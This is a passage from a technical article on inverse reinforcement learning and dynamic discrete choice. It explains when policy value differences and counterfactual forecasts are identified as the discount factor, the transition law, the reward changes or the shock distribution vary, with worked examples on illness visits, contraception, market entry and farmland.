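| 0.95 | 0.379 (0.285 to 0.473) | −0.225 | 0.385 (0.331 to 0.440) | −0.004 |
| 0.99 | 0.409 (0.285 to 0.533) | −0.232 | 0.441 (0.370 to 0.513) | −0.007 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, the interval for visits is −0.253 to −0.197 and the interval for births is −0.019 to 0.011. At a discount factor of zero, only the first day counts, so the first entry for visits implies that about 12% of the men saw a physician on the day they fell ill. The intervals widen as the discount factor rises because later steps count for more and the data determine them less well.

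The arithmetic can be checked by computing the policy values for the illness data from a reward normalised so that working without a visit is worth zero. At 0.95 the values are −1.308 and −0.919, a difference of 0.389, which is close to the 0.379 in the table. The two differences would be equal in an unlimited sample.

Both applications have coverage problems. In the contraception data, 37% of the couples are missing later years that have to be filled in from other couples. In the illness data, not seeing a physician is common enough on any day, but men who go on the first day are probably sicker than the recorded variables show. The calculation uses men who felt well enough to stay away to predict how the illness of those who went would have gone without the visit.

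### Why removing an option gives a positive number

Both applications show a gain from losing a choice at every discount factor. As with the commuter's bicycle, the policy value can rise because it leaves out the extra payoff. For a single decision, a short formula gives the change. Let $p$ be the probability of the option that disappears. The agent spreads this probability over the remaining options in proportion to their old shares, and the policy value changes by

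$$p\times\left(\text{average of }\log\pi_0\text{ over the options kept}-\log p\right).$$

The value difference is positive if the removed option was rarer than the others typically are, because a rare choice has a low pseudo-reward. A rough calculation can treat all the couple-years as one state. Sterilisation has a share of 7.4%, so its pseudo-reward is −2.60, while years with the other two choices average −0.56. The formula gives $0.074 \times 2.04 = 0.151$, not far from the 0.132 that van der Laan and colleagues estimate with the full set of states and a discount factor of zero. Removing temporary contraception instead, which has a share of 75%, would give −1.27.

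So the numbers are positive because physician visits and sterilisation are uncommon choices on any one day or in any one year. To be welfare effects under the shock model, they would have to include the average shock on the chosen action, which Kang shows is minus the logarithm of that action's probability. In the rough calculation for sterilisation, removing the option lowers the average shock by 0.228. Combined with the positive number, this gives a total change of −0.077, the logarithm of the 92.6% probability of the remaining choices. With many steps, the corresponding figure is the average soft value at the start under the pseudo-reward, computed without the removed option. This value is zero when the option is available. An analyst who follows the procedure for re-optimising agents already has an estimate of the figure, because the new policy comes from the same soft Bellman equation.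 It should even be easier to estimate well than the policy value, because the adapted behaviour maximises this total, so small errors in the policy hardly affect it.

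## What happens when the discount factor, the environment or the options change

The estimators above recover the right value difference only if the evaluated policies run in the setting that produced the records. Many practical questions concern a different setting. A hospital may want to know whether a guideline would still beat current practice after the hospital improves its post-operative care. Or its managers may give patients' later years more weight than its physicians do.

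Two policies can still be compared if the starting states change, as long as both policies share them. But Van der Laan and colleagues warn that if the discount factor or the transition law changes, rewards that fit the same behaviour generally disagree about the difference in value between the policies.

### A more patient or less patient evaluator

Suppose the agent discounts at $\gamma$ and the evaluator at $\gamma'$. Add and subtract $\gamma' PV^\dagger$ in the identity behind the pseudo-reward:

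$$\log\pi_0 = r^\dagger + \gamma' PV^\dagger - V^\dagger - (\gamma'-\gamma)PV^\dagger.$$

Now discount at $\gamma'$ and sum along the path of a policy $\pi$. The second and third terms telescope to minus the soft value of the starting state, as before. The last term doesn't telescope, so for two policies with the same starting states,

$$\text{true difference} = \text{pseudo-reward difference} + (\gamma'-\gamma)\,G,$$

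where $G$ is the gap between the policies in $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma'^t V^\dagger(S_{t+1})\right]$, the discounted soft value of the states they lead to.

In the two-state example, the agent discounts at 0.5 and the soft values of $x$ and $y$ are 4 and 0. Suppose an evaluator who discounts at 0.9 compares always-stay with always-move, starting in $x$. The pseudo-reward puts always-stay ahead by 9.52. To get the true margin, we add the difference between the policies' discounted soft values, multiplied by 0.4, the difference between the two discount factors. Counted from the next state onward, the discounted soft values sum to 40 for always-stay, which remains in $x$, and 18.95 for always-move, which is in $x$ every other step. The difference of 21.05 times 0.4 is 8.42, so the true margin is 17.94. The pseudo-reward therefore ranks the two policies correctly but gives only about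 half the true margin.

An evaluator who cares only about the present step has $\gamma' = 0$. The pseudo-reward still favours always-stay by 1.39, but the true difference is −0.61 because the latent reward for moving from $x$ is higher. The agent usually avoids moving from $x$ because of where that leads. The destination doesn't matter to this evaluator, but the pseudo-reward still penalises moving for its low probability. The pseudo-reward gives the wrong sign for every $\gamma'$ below about 0.14.

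The observer can't apply the correction because it depends on soft values that the records don't determine. At $\gamma' = 0.9$ the true margin is 9.52 plus 2.11 times $V^\dagger(x)-V^\dagger(y)$. Any value of that difference fits the agent's behaviour, so the margin could be any number.

We can still tell when the error will be small, because the gap $G$ is at most the spread of the soft value across states divided by $1-\gamma'$. If the agent discounts at 0.90 and the evaluator at 0.95, the error can therefore be as large as the whole spread. With 0.95 and 0.99, it can be four times the spread. Even a small difference between the discount factors can cause a large error when both are close to 1.

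### A different transition law

Now keep the discount factor and change the transition law from $P$ to $P'$. The pseudo-reward contains $\gamma PV^\dagger$, the prospects that each action used to offer. Along a path generated by $P'$, the telescoping would need $\gamma P'V^\dagger$ instead. The same manoeuvre as before gives

$$\text{true difference} = \text{pseudo-reward difference} + \gamma\,G',$$

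where $G'$ is the gap between the policies in $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\{(P'-P)V^\dagger\}(S_t,A_t)\right]$, with the expectation taken under the new law.

If operations at the hospital used to cause many complications, the physician rarely operated, and $\log\pi_0$ for operating is very negative. After better post-operative care removes most of the complications, an analyst who keeps using the old log-probabilities still penalizes each operation for complications that no longer happen.

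Suppose that choosing "move" in the two-state example now leaves the agent where it is. From $x$, the pseudo-reward gives $2\times(-0.223)$ for always-stay and $2\times(-1.609)$ for always-move, a margin of 2.77 in favour of always-stay. But each attempt to move now leads to $x$, with a soft value of 4, instead of $y$, with a soft value of 0. Over all steps, this adds 4 to the value of always-move. The true margin is $2.77-4=-1.23$, so always-move is better.

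This calculation keeps the latent reward for attempting to move at 2.391. If some of that reward was for arriving in $y$, the failure of "move" changes the latent reward too. We can't tell from the records how much of it was for arriving, because every attempt to move from $x$ succeeded.

Van der Laan and colleagues show how to estimate, with a confidence interval, the value that an agent maximising $\log\pi_0$ would obtain under a known new transition law. The interval is valid for that value, but the observed agent may have a different reward and so may behave differently from that agent once the environment changes.

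### Stopping the count early

An evaluator may count only the first $T$ steps, perhaps because the budget covers one year. The telescoping sum then leaves a term, $\gamma^T V^\dagger(S_T)$, that no longer vanishes. The true difference between the policies equals the pseudo-reward difference minus $\gamma^T$ times the difference in their expected soft values at step $T$.

| Steps counted | Pseudo-reward margin | True margin |
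|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | −0.61 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 1.47 |
| No limit | 2.16 | 2.16 |

(The margins are for always-stay over always-move from $x$, with $\gamma=0.5$.)

After two steps both policies are in $x$, so the soft values of their final states cancel and the answer is exact. The same holds whenever two policies finish in the same mix of states. For example, two maintenance schedules that both end with a new engine can be compared over the period up to that replacement. Otherwise the error shrinks only as fast as $\gamma^T$. With monthly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a one-year count still has an error of 89% of the gap in soft value.

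The error comes from a mismatch between the agent's horizon and the evaluator's. If the agent's problem also ends at step $T$, as when a patient's illness ends, then the soft value after $T$ is zero for the agent too, and the error does not arise. An evaluator who wants the effect of a temporary rule can avoid the error by also counting the steps after the rule expires.

### Which changes are harmless

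In economics, a *counterfactual* is a prediction about a setting that differs from the observed one. It is identified if every reward that fits the data leads to the same prediction. According to Kalouptsidi and colleagues, Aguirregabiria showed in 2010 that behaviour after a known addition to payoffs is identified when the agent has two options and a finite horizon. In 2014, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, and separately Norets and Tang, extended this result to infinite horizons and found that behaviour under new transition probabilities is generally not identified. Arcidiacono and Miller extended both results to more than two options and to payoffs that change over time. Kalouptsidi and colleagues then found a single condition for identification that applies to almost any change.

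Their condition can be stated in terms of shaping. Any two rewards that fit the observed behaviour differ by a shaping term. Behaviour after the change is identified if this difference is also a shaping term for the new discount factor and transition law.

To turn this into algebra, write $r_a$ for the list of action $a$'s rewards across all states and $P_a$ for the matrix of its transition probabilities. Two rewards that fit differ by $(I-\gamma P_a)c$, with the same $c$ for every action. Let the change replace $r_a$ by $H_a r_a + g_a$, where the matrix $H_a$ and the list $g_a$ are known, and replace $P_a$ by $\tilde P_a$. The two rewards now differ by $H_a(I-\gamma P_a)c$, and the agent behaves identically under both if some $\tilde c$ satisfies

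$$H_a(I-\gamma P_a)c = (I-\gamma\tilde P_a)\tilde c \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

Pick a reference action $J$, solve its equation for $\tilde c$, and substitute the result into the others. They hold for every $c$ exactly when

$$H_a A_a = \tilde A_a H_J, \qquad A_a = (I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_J)^{-1},$$

where $\tilde A_a$ is the same matrix computed from the new transitions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues get there by another route. They treat the reference action's rewards as free parameters, one per state, and ask when the new choice probabilities don't depend on them. For changes that aren't linear in the reward, derivatives take the place of $H_a$, and the condition must hold at every reward that fits.

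The condition depends only on the estimated transition law and the definition of the change, so an analyst can check it by computer before estimating any reward. When the condition holds, $\tilde c$ cancels from comparisons between policies in the new setting, as $c$ did in the old one, so value differences are identified there too.

If only the transitions or the discount factor change, every $H_a$ is the identity matrix and the condition reduces to $A_a=\tilde A_a$. In the two-state example, with "stay" as the reference, the matrix for "move" is

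$$A = \begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 the entries become 10 and −9. With a discount factor of zero, or with "move" out of order, $A$ becomes the identity matrix. All three changes therefore fail, in agreement with the errors found above. They also defeat forecasts of the agent's own behaviour. If the agent lost all interest in the future, it would stay in $x$ only 35% of the time, whereas an agent with the pseudo-reward would go on staying 80% of the time. (The question is a real one in applied work. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite a study of the market for LCD televisions that asked how it would have evolved with short-sighted buyers.)

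### A bonus is easier to predict than a percentage

Adding a known amount to some rewards always passes the test, because it leaves every $H_a$ equal to the identity. The observer adds the same amount to the pseudo-reward. Suppose the two-state agent receives a bonus of 1 each time it moves out of $x$. Solving the soft Bellman equation with $\log\pi_0$ plus the bonus as the reward shows that the probability of moving from $x$ rises from 20% to 37% and the soft value of $x$ rises by 0.47. The latent reward gives the same probabilities and the same rise in value.

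Suppose instead that the reward for moving from $x$ is multiplied by 1.1. The latent reward goes from 2.391 to 2.630, and the agent moves more often. The pseudo-reward goes from −1.609 to −1.770, and an agent with that reward moves less often. Because the true reward is unknown, so are the size and, in this case, even the sign of a 10% change.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that a proportional change can pass only if it multiplies the rewards of all actions in a state by the same factor. This condition is not sufficient when the factor varies between states. If the factor differs in every state, the change passes only when actions do not affect the next state, which makes the problem static. Only three kinds of change to the rewards pass under every transition law: adding known amounts, multiplying all rewards by one common factor, and adding the same number to every reward.

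Rust forecast how often Zurcher would replace engines at different replacement costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues represent this as a percentage increase in the replacement cost and show that it fails their condition. Rust could make the forecast only because he had assumed that the replacement cost doesn't vary with mileage and that running a new engine costs nothing. A fixed surcharge of \$800 would meet the condition, but only if the observer knew how many dollars one unit of reward is worth, since $g_a$ has to be in the same units as $\log\pi_0$.

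### Behaviour can be predictable when welfare is not

Kalouptsidi and colleagues measure welfare by the soft value, shocks included, and ask how much a change would raise or lower it. This requires more than predicting behaviour. Two rewards that fit may assign soft values that differ by $c$ before the change and by $\tilde c$ after it, so they agree on the gain only if $\tilde c=c$. In matrix form, the extra condition is

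$$H_J=(I-\gamma\tilde P_J)(I-\gamma P_J)^{-1}.$$

Adding a known bonus to the rewards meets this condition. Doubling all rewards does not, because it also doubles the soft value the agent started with, which the records don't determine. The observer can still predict how the agent will behave after the doubling. The results for the common cases follow.

| Change from the observed setting | Are behaviour and value differences identified? | Is the change in the agent's welfare identified? |
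|---|---|---|
| New starting states, shared by both policies | Yes | No |
| Known amounts added to some rewards | Yes | Yes |
| An option removed, with the states and other transitions as before | Yes | Yes |
| A new option whose reward and transitions are one known weighted average of existing ones | Yes | Yes |
| Any other new option with an unknown reward | No | No |
| All rewards multiplied by one known factor | Yes | No |
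| One action's rewards changed by a percentage | No | No |
| One group's rewards for a single action replaced by another group's | No | No |
| All of one group's rewards replaced by another group's | Only if $A_a$ is the same for both groups | No |
| New transition law or discount factor | Only if $A_a$ stays the same | No |
| Evaluation stops after $T$ steps | Only if the policies' expected soft values at step $T$ agree | No |

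Removing options differs from adding them because the hospital's records contain choices that reveal how a withdrawn treatment compared with the others, but no choices involving a drug it hasn't stocked yet.

Removing an action can also eliminate states. If the state includes last year's action, banning an action eliminates the state of having just taken it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that behaviour after the ban is still identified when the rest of the state evolves independently of the agent's choices.

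### A firm that enters and leaves a market

Applied economists often assume one reward and use it for every forecast. In *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013) point out that standard data don't separately identify three parts of a firm's payoff: the fixed cost of operating, the cost of entering, and the scrap value the firm recovers when it leaves. Researchers commonly set one of the three to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated a firm whose true payoffs they knew to see how this assumption affects forecasts.

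Each period the firm is either in the market or out of it, and demand is high, medium or low. The discount factor is 0.95. The true entry cost is 9, the scrap value 10 and the fixed cost 5.5. The observer knows the firm's choice probabilities exactly and can work out its operating profits from prices and quantities.

An observer who sets the scrap value to zero infers an entry cost of −0.5, as though someone paid the firm to enter. Entering is less attractive without the prospect of scrap, so the model needs a lower entry cost to explain why the firm still enters. An observer who sets the fixed cost to zero infers an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. Both models fit the firm's behaviour perfectly, because they differ from the truth only by shaping terms. In one model, $c$ is −10 for a firm that was active last period, and in the other it is 110. (For a firm that was out of the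 market, $c$ is zero.)

The table shows the predicted probability that an outside firm enters when demand is low.

| Change | Truth | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Entry cost taken from a second market | 91.4% | 81.7% | 100.0% |
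| All demand levels equally likely | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The subsidy of 0.9 and the 10% cut are the same policy when the entry cost is 9. The policy's effect doesn't depend on the normalisation when it is stated as a subsidy of 0.9, but the 10% cut becomes a tax of 0.05 in the first model, where the entry cost is −0.5, and a subsidy of 11.35 in the second. The welfare forecasts are worse, since the true gain for an outside firm facing low demand is 5.5, while the two models give −0.3 and 89.8.

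In the fourth row, the firm gets the lower entry cost of a more profitable market. The true saving is 3. Estimating both markets with the scrap value set to zero gives a saving of 1.1, while setting the fixed cost to zero gives 50.5. Both models at least get the direction right here, but an analyst could not tell this from the data.

The last row is identified even though it changes the transition law, because the observer knows more than behaviour. Operating profits are known, and the model assumes that the other three components don't depend on demand. The rewards still consistent with this information differ by a $c$ that depends only on whether the firm was active, and a new demand process doesn't affect that. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that such forecasts are identified in a wide class of models with this structure, and observe that most published forecasts with new transition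 laws come from models in this class. The forecasts depend on the assumed structure being right. When Aguirregabiria and Suzuki instead changed how a firm's own status evolves, the normalised model gave predictions in the wrong direction.

### Farmland and a fertiliser tax

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested this on data from American farmland, covering 515 counties in 2010–2013, with data going back to 2008 for 132 of them. Each year the owner of a field either plants crops or doesn't, and the model's state includes the number of years since the field last had crops. An earlier study by Scott had assumed that leaving a field unplanted carries no cost or benefit beyond its observable returns. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated the model with this assumption and then without it, this time using the resale price of land as a measure of the owner's value function.

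They then made two forecasts. A permanent 10% rise in crop returns increases cropland by roughly 5.7% under both methods. This agreement is more a check on the algebra than a test of the model, because both methods use the same estimate of how strongly owners respond to returns.

The second forecast is for a change that resembles a fertiliser tax. Leaving a field fallow for a year lets the soil recover and saves fertiliser, so the experiment lowers the payoff from immediate replanting by a tenth of the estimated benefit of a fallow year. Scott's assumption leads to a forecast that the tax would *increase* cropland by 32%, while using resale prices leads to a forecast that cropland would fall by 16%.

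The reversal comes from the estimated benefit of leaving land fallow. Under Scott's assumption, planting after a fallow year costs \$2,584 an acre on average, compared with \$722 for replanting at once. Fallow then appears to do harm, and the tax becomes a subsidy. With resale prices, the estimates are \$1,119 and \$1,229, which makes more agricultural sense. Their confidence intervals are wide (\$284 to \$4,020 and \$804 to \$2,700, respectively), so the size of the benefit remains uncertain. The method also assumes that a field sells for exactly what it is worth to its owner. Still, the data rejected Scott's assumption, and two models that fit farmers' choices equally well gave opposite predictions about whether a tax would shrink or expand cropland.

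### Why choices do not reveal the discount factor

All of this assumes that the analyst knows the agent's discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that it can't be identified from choices alone, because for any discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, some reward explains the data perfectly.

Observed behaviour doesn't determine the discount factor. The pseudo-reward $\log\pi_0$ has a soft value of zero in every state, so the discount factor multiplies zero, and an agent with this reward behaves the same way whatever its discount factor. More generally, for any discount factor $\hat\gamma$ and any function $v$ of the state, an agent with that discount factor and the reward $\log\pi_0+v-\hat\gamma Pv$ produces the observed behaviour. For example, someone who sees a physician avoid a risky operation can't tell whether the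 physician dislikes operating or worries about its later consequences.

Separating the two explanations requires a situation in which the future varies while the present reward stays the same. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study assumptions of this kind, which economists call exclusion restrictions. Zurcher's buses provide the simplest case. Suppose that replacing an engine always costs the same and always leads to the same fresh start, so that its long-run value is one number $R$ at every mileage. The softmax rule then gives $V^\dagger(s)=R+m(s)$, where $m(s)=-\log\pi_0(\text{replace}\mid s)$. Suppose also that keeping an engine costs the same this month at mileages $s_1$ and $s_2$. Write $L(s)$ for the log-odds of keeping over replacing. Subtracting one mileage from the other removes the rewards and $R$, leaving

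$$L(s_1)-L(s_2)=\gamma\left\{\mathbb{E}[m(S')\mid s_1,\text{keep}]-\mathbb{E}[m(S')\mid s_2,\text{keep}]\right\}.$$

The observer can estimate every term in the equation except the discount factor $\gamma$. If the left side is 0.18 and the braces contain 0.20, $\gamma$ is 0.18/0.20 = 0.9. The weak point is the assumption that running costs are equal at different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord themselves call questionable for buses.

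A better example is an American drug-insurance scheme in which patients paid 25% of their costs until their spending for the year reached \$2,510, and then the full price until it reached \$5,726. A patient just below the \$2,510 threshold pays the same for today's prescription as one well below it, but has more reason to cut back. Someone who ignores the future would cut back only after crossing the threshold. Drivers who buy petrol more often as they approach a loyalty reward provide similar evidence.

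Abbring and Daljord show that one such restriction is usually not enough to determine the discount factor, although many researchers believed it was. The right-hand side is generally not a straight line in $\gamma$, so more than one value can satisfy the restriction. In one of their examples with three states, both 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data. A weak response to a change in prospects could come from an agent who cares little about the future and faces a large change, or from one who cares a great deal about the future but for whom the change is small at that higher discount factor. They prove that a restriction typically leaves a finite number of candidates, apart from values very close to 1. When the effect of today's choice disappears after one standard action, as it does when Zurcher replaces an engine, at most one candidate remains.

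A known final period also helps because nobody plans beyond it, so choices in that period reveal differences in immediate reward. If those rewards were the same one period earlier, any difference in behaviour between the two periods reflects concern for the future.

Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, use assumptions about the shape of the reward, for example that it rises with some variable or does so at a diminishing rate. Each assumption yields equations or inequalities that the discount factor must satisfy. These can identify the discount factor without fixing the reward of any action in advance, even when the reward remains ambiguous. All these methods take the distribution of the shocks as known. Abbring and Daljord report a result of Norets and Tang that every discount factor is possible again when this distribution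 is unknown and the shocks are restricted only by independence over time and smoothness.

### Assuming the wrong discount factor

In practice, most researchers choose a plausible number such as 0.95. What a wrong choice does depends on the question.

If the analyst wants the value difference by the agent's own standard, including the future, the correct answer is the total of log-probabilities discounted at the agent's true $\gamma$. The pseudo-reward doesn't depend on the discount factor, so a wrong guess only changes how the same numbers are discounted. In the two-state example, the margin of always-stay over always-move is 1.39, 2.16 or 9.52 for assumed discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. Most of this growth comes from giving later steps more weight. The margins become 1.39, 1.08 and 0.95 when multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which converts the totals to averages per step.

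The sign of the value difference can change with the discount factor. If a guideline's expected log-probability is higher than current practice's by 1 today, lower by 1.5 at the next step and equal from then on, the value difference is $1-1.5\gamma$. The guideline is then better for an agent with a discount factor below two-thirds and worse for a more patient one.

Forecasts of behaviour can be more sensitive to the assumed discount factor. If "move" is again removed from $y$, the agent can never leave $y$. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0 then predicts that the agent will stay in $x$ 80% of the time, as it always has. The prediction is 88% with the true value of 0.5 and 99.6% with 0.9, although an analyst using any of these values would have matched the original behaviour exactly.

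In their two survey analyses, van der Laan and colleagues found gains at every discount factor they tried, so the signs don't depend on how patient the men and the couples were. But each estimate applies only to people who themselves discount at the stated rate. A patient government can't use the estimate for 0.99 to judge the choices of impatient people, because that comparison would again depend on the unknown soft values.

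## What happens when the model of choice is wrong

An observer who knows the agent's discount factor and transition law still has to assume that the agent is soft-optimal. Van der Laan and colleagues' theorem depends on this assumption, which the observer can't confirm from the behaviour policy. Any policy that gives every action positive probability is soft-optimal when the reward is the logarithm of that policy. The model therefore fits every such agent perfectly in a single environment, and the formula always produces a value difference.

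A machine with no aims could choose its action by drawing a random number at each step, staying 80% of the time in $x$ and 50% of the time in $y$. An observer would calculate, as before, that always-stay beats always-move by 2.162, although neither policy is better for the machine.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* separates a wrong model of choice from the statistical problem of a classifier too simple to represent the behaviour policy. The analyst can usually discover the statistical problem by testing the classifier on new choices, and can then try a richer one. If the agent doesn't choose as the model assumes, the reward that the model implies is still well defined, but it may not be the agent's, even if the classifier is perfect.

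### Shocks from another distribution

In the mildest case, the agent responds optimally to private information, as Rust supposed, but the shocks aren't Gumbel. Researchers mostly choose the Gumbel distribution because it makes computation easy, as Christensen and Connault point out in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019). If the observer knows the true distribution, the theorem still holds with a different pseudo-reward.

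The derivation uses a decomposition from Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity*. Let $v_a(s)$ be the long-run value of action $a$ before its shock, and let $e_b(s)$ be the average shock on action $b$ when the agent chooses it. The supplement to their article splits the value of a state into these two parts:

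$$V^\dagger(s) = \sum_b \pi_0(b \mid s)\,v_b(s) + \sum_b \pi_0(b \mid s)\,e_b(s).$$

Subtracting $v_a(s)$ from both sides gives the gap between the value of the state and the value of action $a$,

$$\psi_a = V^\dagger(s) - v_a(s) = \sum_b \pi_0(b \mid s)\{v_b(s)-v_a(s)\} + \sum_b \pi_0(b \mid s)\,e_b(s).$$

By Hotz and Miller's result, the choice probabilities determine every difference $v_b - v_a$. Those differences determine which shocks lead to which choice, and therefore $e_b$ as well. So $\psi_a$ depends on the state only through the choice probabilities, and the observer can compute it. Since $v_a = r^\dagger + \gamma PV^\dagger$, rearranging the definition of $\psi_a$ gives

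$$-\psi_a(\pi_0) = r^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,(PV^\dagger)(s,a) - V^\dagger(s).$$

This is the identity behind the pseudo-reward, with $-\psi_a$ in place of $\log\pi_0$. The soft values telescope as before. For Gumbel shocks, Kang's formula for the average payoff of a chosen action gives $\psi_a = -\log\pi_0(a \mid s)$, which recovers the original result.

With two actions, only the difference between the two shocks matters. For each probability of choosing the better action, the table shows the required gap between the actions' long-run values, in standard deviations of the shock difference.

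| Probability of the better action | Gap with Gumbel shocks | Gap with normal shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.53 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 3.81 | 3.09 |

Gumbel and normal shocks with the same standard deviation give nearly the same choice probabilities until choices become very one-sided. Large differences between shocks are more common with Gumbel shocks, so it takes a bigger gap in value to make choices of the lower-valued option rare.

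Assuming the wrong distribution for the shocks can change a ranking. Suppose a hospital compares two guidelines for decisions that don't affect one another. Guideline A overrules the physician once, in a case where the physician would give the usual treatment 99% of the time. Guideline B overrules the physician three times, in cases where the physician would give the usual treatment 80% of the time. With Gumbel shocks, A loses 2.53 and B loses 2.29, so B is better. With normal shocks, the losses are 2.33 and 2.52, so A is better.

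The observer can't tell from the behaviour policy which distribution the shocks follow, because an agent with the reward $-\psi_a$ and normal shocks behaves exactly like an agent with the reward $\log\pi_0$ and Gumbel shocks.

### Agents that never make mistakes

If the agent always takes one of its best actions, some actions have a probability of zero, and the logarithms of those probabilities are infinite. We can then no longer infer anything about the stakes from how often the agent makes mistakes.

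The observer is left with inequalities. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate a result of Ng and Russell as a formula for every reward that fits. With discounting it reads

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,(PV)(s,a) - A(s,a),$$

where $V$ can be any function of the state, and $A$ is zero for the actions that the agent takes and zero or positive for the others. The first two terms form a shaping term, so they cancel when we compare policies. What remains is

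$$V_r(\pi_0) - V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the observed policy is at least as good as any other. Its advantage could be zero, because a reward that is zero everywhere always fits the observed behaviour, or it could be very large.

Observed behaviour usually doesn't determine which of two new policies is better. If one guideline changes the treatment of heart patients and another changes the treatment of diabetics, either one comes out worse if $A$ is large enough for its patients. The one exception is that a policy can't be better than another if it makes every departure from the agent's behaviour at least as often, with later occasions discounted.

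Since many rewards fit the same behaviour, Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 that algorithms should return all of them, which they called the feasible set. Their definition required the agent's behaviour to be optimal in every state. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) requires only that the behaviour earn the highest total reward from the starting states, because an analyst with a fixed dataset can't learn what the agent would do in states it never reaches.

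Such data also don't show what untried actions would have led to. Lazzati and colleagues therefore define two sets of rewards, those that fit under every transition law consistent with the records and those that fit under at least one. The true feasible set lies between the two, and the researchers prove that no data of this kind could narrow the range further. A gap between the two sets doesn't affect the sign of a comparison with the observed policy, but only because that sign follows from assuming that the agent is optimal rather than from the records.

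An analyst who mistakes a perfect optimiser for a soft-optimal agent can still get finite estimates, but they will depend on the number of cases observed. Suppose the physician has given the usual treatment in all of 500 similar cases, and the analyst avoids a probability of zero by adding half a case to the count for the alternative. The pseudo-reward for the alternative is then about −6.9. With 50,000 cases and still no exception, it is −11.5. The estimated penalty for departing from the usual treatment has grown by 4.6, although the physician's behaviour and reward have not changed.

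### Errors with a direction

People also make predictable errors. They put off unpleasant tasks, overrate familiar treatments and persist with failing plans. It would be convenient to learn these biases from the same record as the reward.

In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann described behaviour as the joint product of a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy, and asked whether an observer could infer both at once. They proved several impossibility theorems, as Skalse and Abate recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). One result is that preferring simple combinations of planner and reward doesn't rule out degenerate ones.

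It's easy to construct such combinations for any behaviour policy:

- The agent is soft-optimal, and its reward is $\log\pi_0$.
- The agent has the reward $-\log\pi_0$ and pursues the opposite of what it wants.
- The agent follows $\pi_0$ out of habit, and its reward could be anything.

In the two-state example, always-stay beats always-move by 2.162 under the first description and loses by the same amount under the second. Under the third, the difference can be any number. Once we have the policy, each of these descriptions takes only a few more words, while a realistic account of someone's biases and values would be long, so preferring simpler descriptions favours the wrong answers.

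The sign of every value difference depends on the assumption that the agent is trying to succeed. Few people would doubt this about a physician's work as a whole, but the assumption is less safe for particular kinds of decisions.

A person decides each day whether to exercise. Compared with skipping it, exercise gives a reward of $-1$ today and $1.5$ tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 1.5 = 0.35$. But when deciding, the person gives later rewards only half their proper weight, so exercise seems to be worth $-1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 1.5 = -0.325$, and the softmax rule gives it a probability of 42%. An observer who compares log-probabilities concludes that skipping exercise is better by 0.325 a day, when it is worse by 0.35 if later rewards get their proper weight.

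(One could object that the person deciding today really does care less about tomorrow. But tomorrow the same person will regret today's choice, so there is no longer a single standard for a policy value to measure.)

Psychologists have found that people often discount in roughly this way, with a steep drop after the present. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that the behaviour of such agents is generally not enough to identify the correct optimal policy.

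### Which departures are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes about how an agent chooses are harmless. The observer assumes one model of choice, but the agent follows another. The observer then picks any reward that reproduces the agent's behaviour under the assumed model. The observer has unlimited data, there are finitely many states and actions, and every state is reachable. A mistake is harmless for ranking if the chosen reward always puts all policies in the same order as the true reward. It is harmless for planning if the two rewards always have the same optimal policies.

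For the soft-optimal model, they prove that assuming the wrong temperature doesn't change how policies are ranked, but any other mistake about the agent can. The ranking is still correct if the temperature depends on the agent's reward, but not necessarily if it varies from state to state.

Their theorem about rewards also applies to value differences. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Two rewards put all these sums in the same order only if, apart from a shaping term, one is a positive multiple of the other. So if the observer can rank every pair of policies correctly using $\log\pi_0$ as the reward, $\log\pi_0$ must equal a positive multiple of the latent reward plus a shaping term, and the agent is soft-optimal at some temperature. For any other agent, the observer ranks at least one pair of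 policies incorrectly, but may still be right about the pair the hospital cares about.

How wrong the numbers are depends partly on what the agent expects of its own future choices. Suppose that an agent applies the softmax rule to $r^\dagger + \gamma PU$, where $U(s)$ is the total that it expects to collect from state $s$ onward. Let $L(s)$ be the logarithm of the sum of exponentials in that rule. Then

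$$\log\pi_0(a \mid s) + L(s) - U(s) = r^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,(PU)(s,a) - U(s).$$

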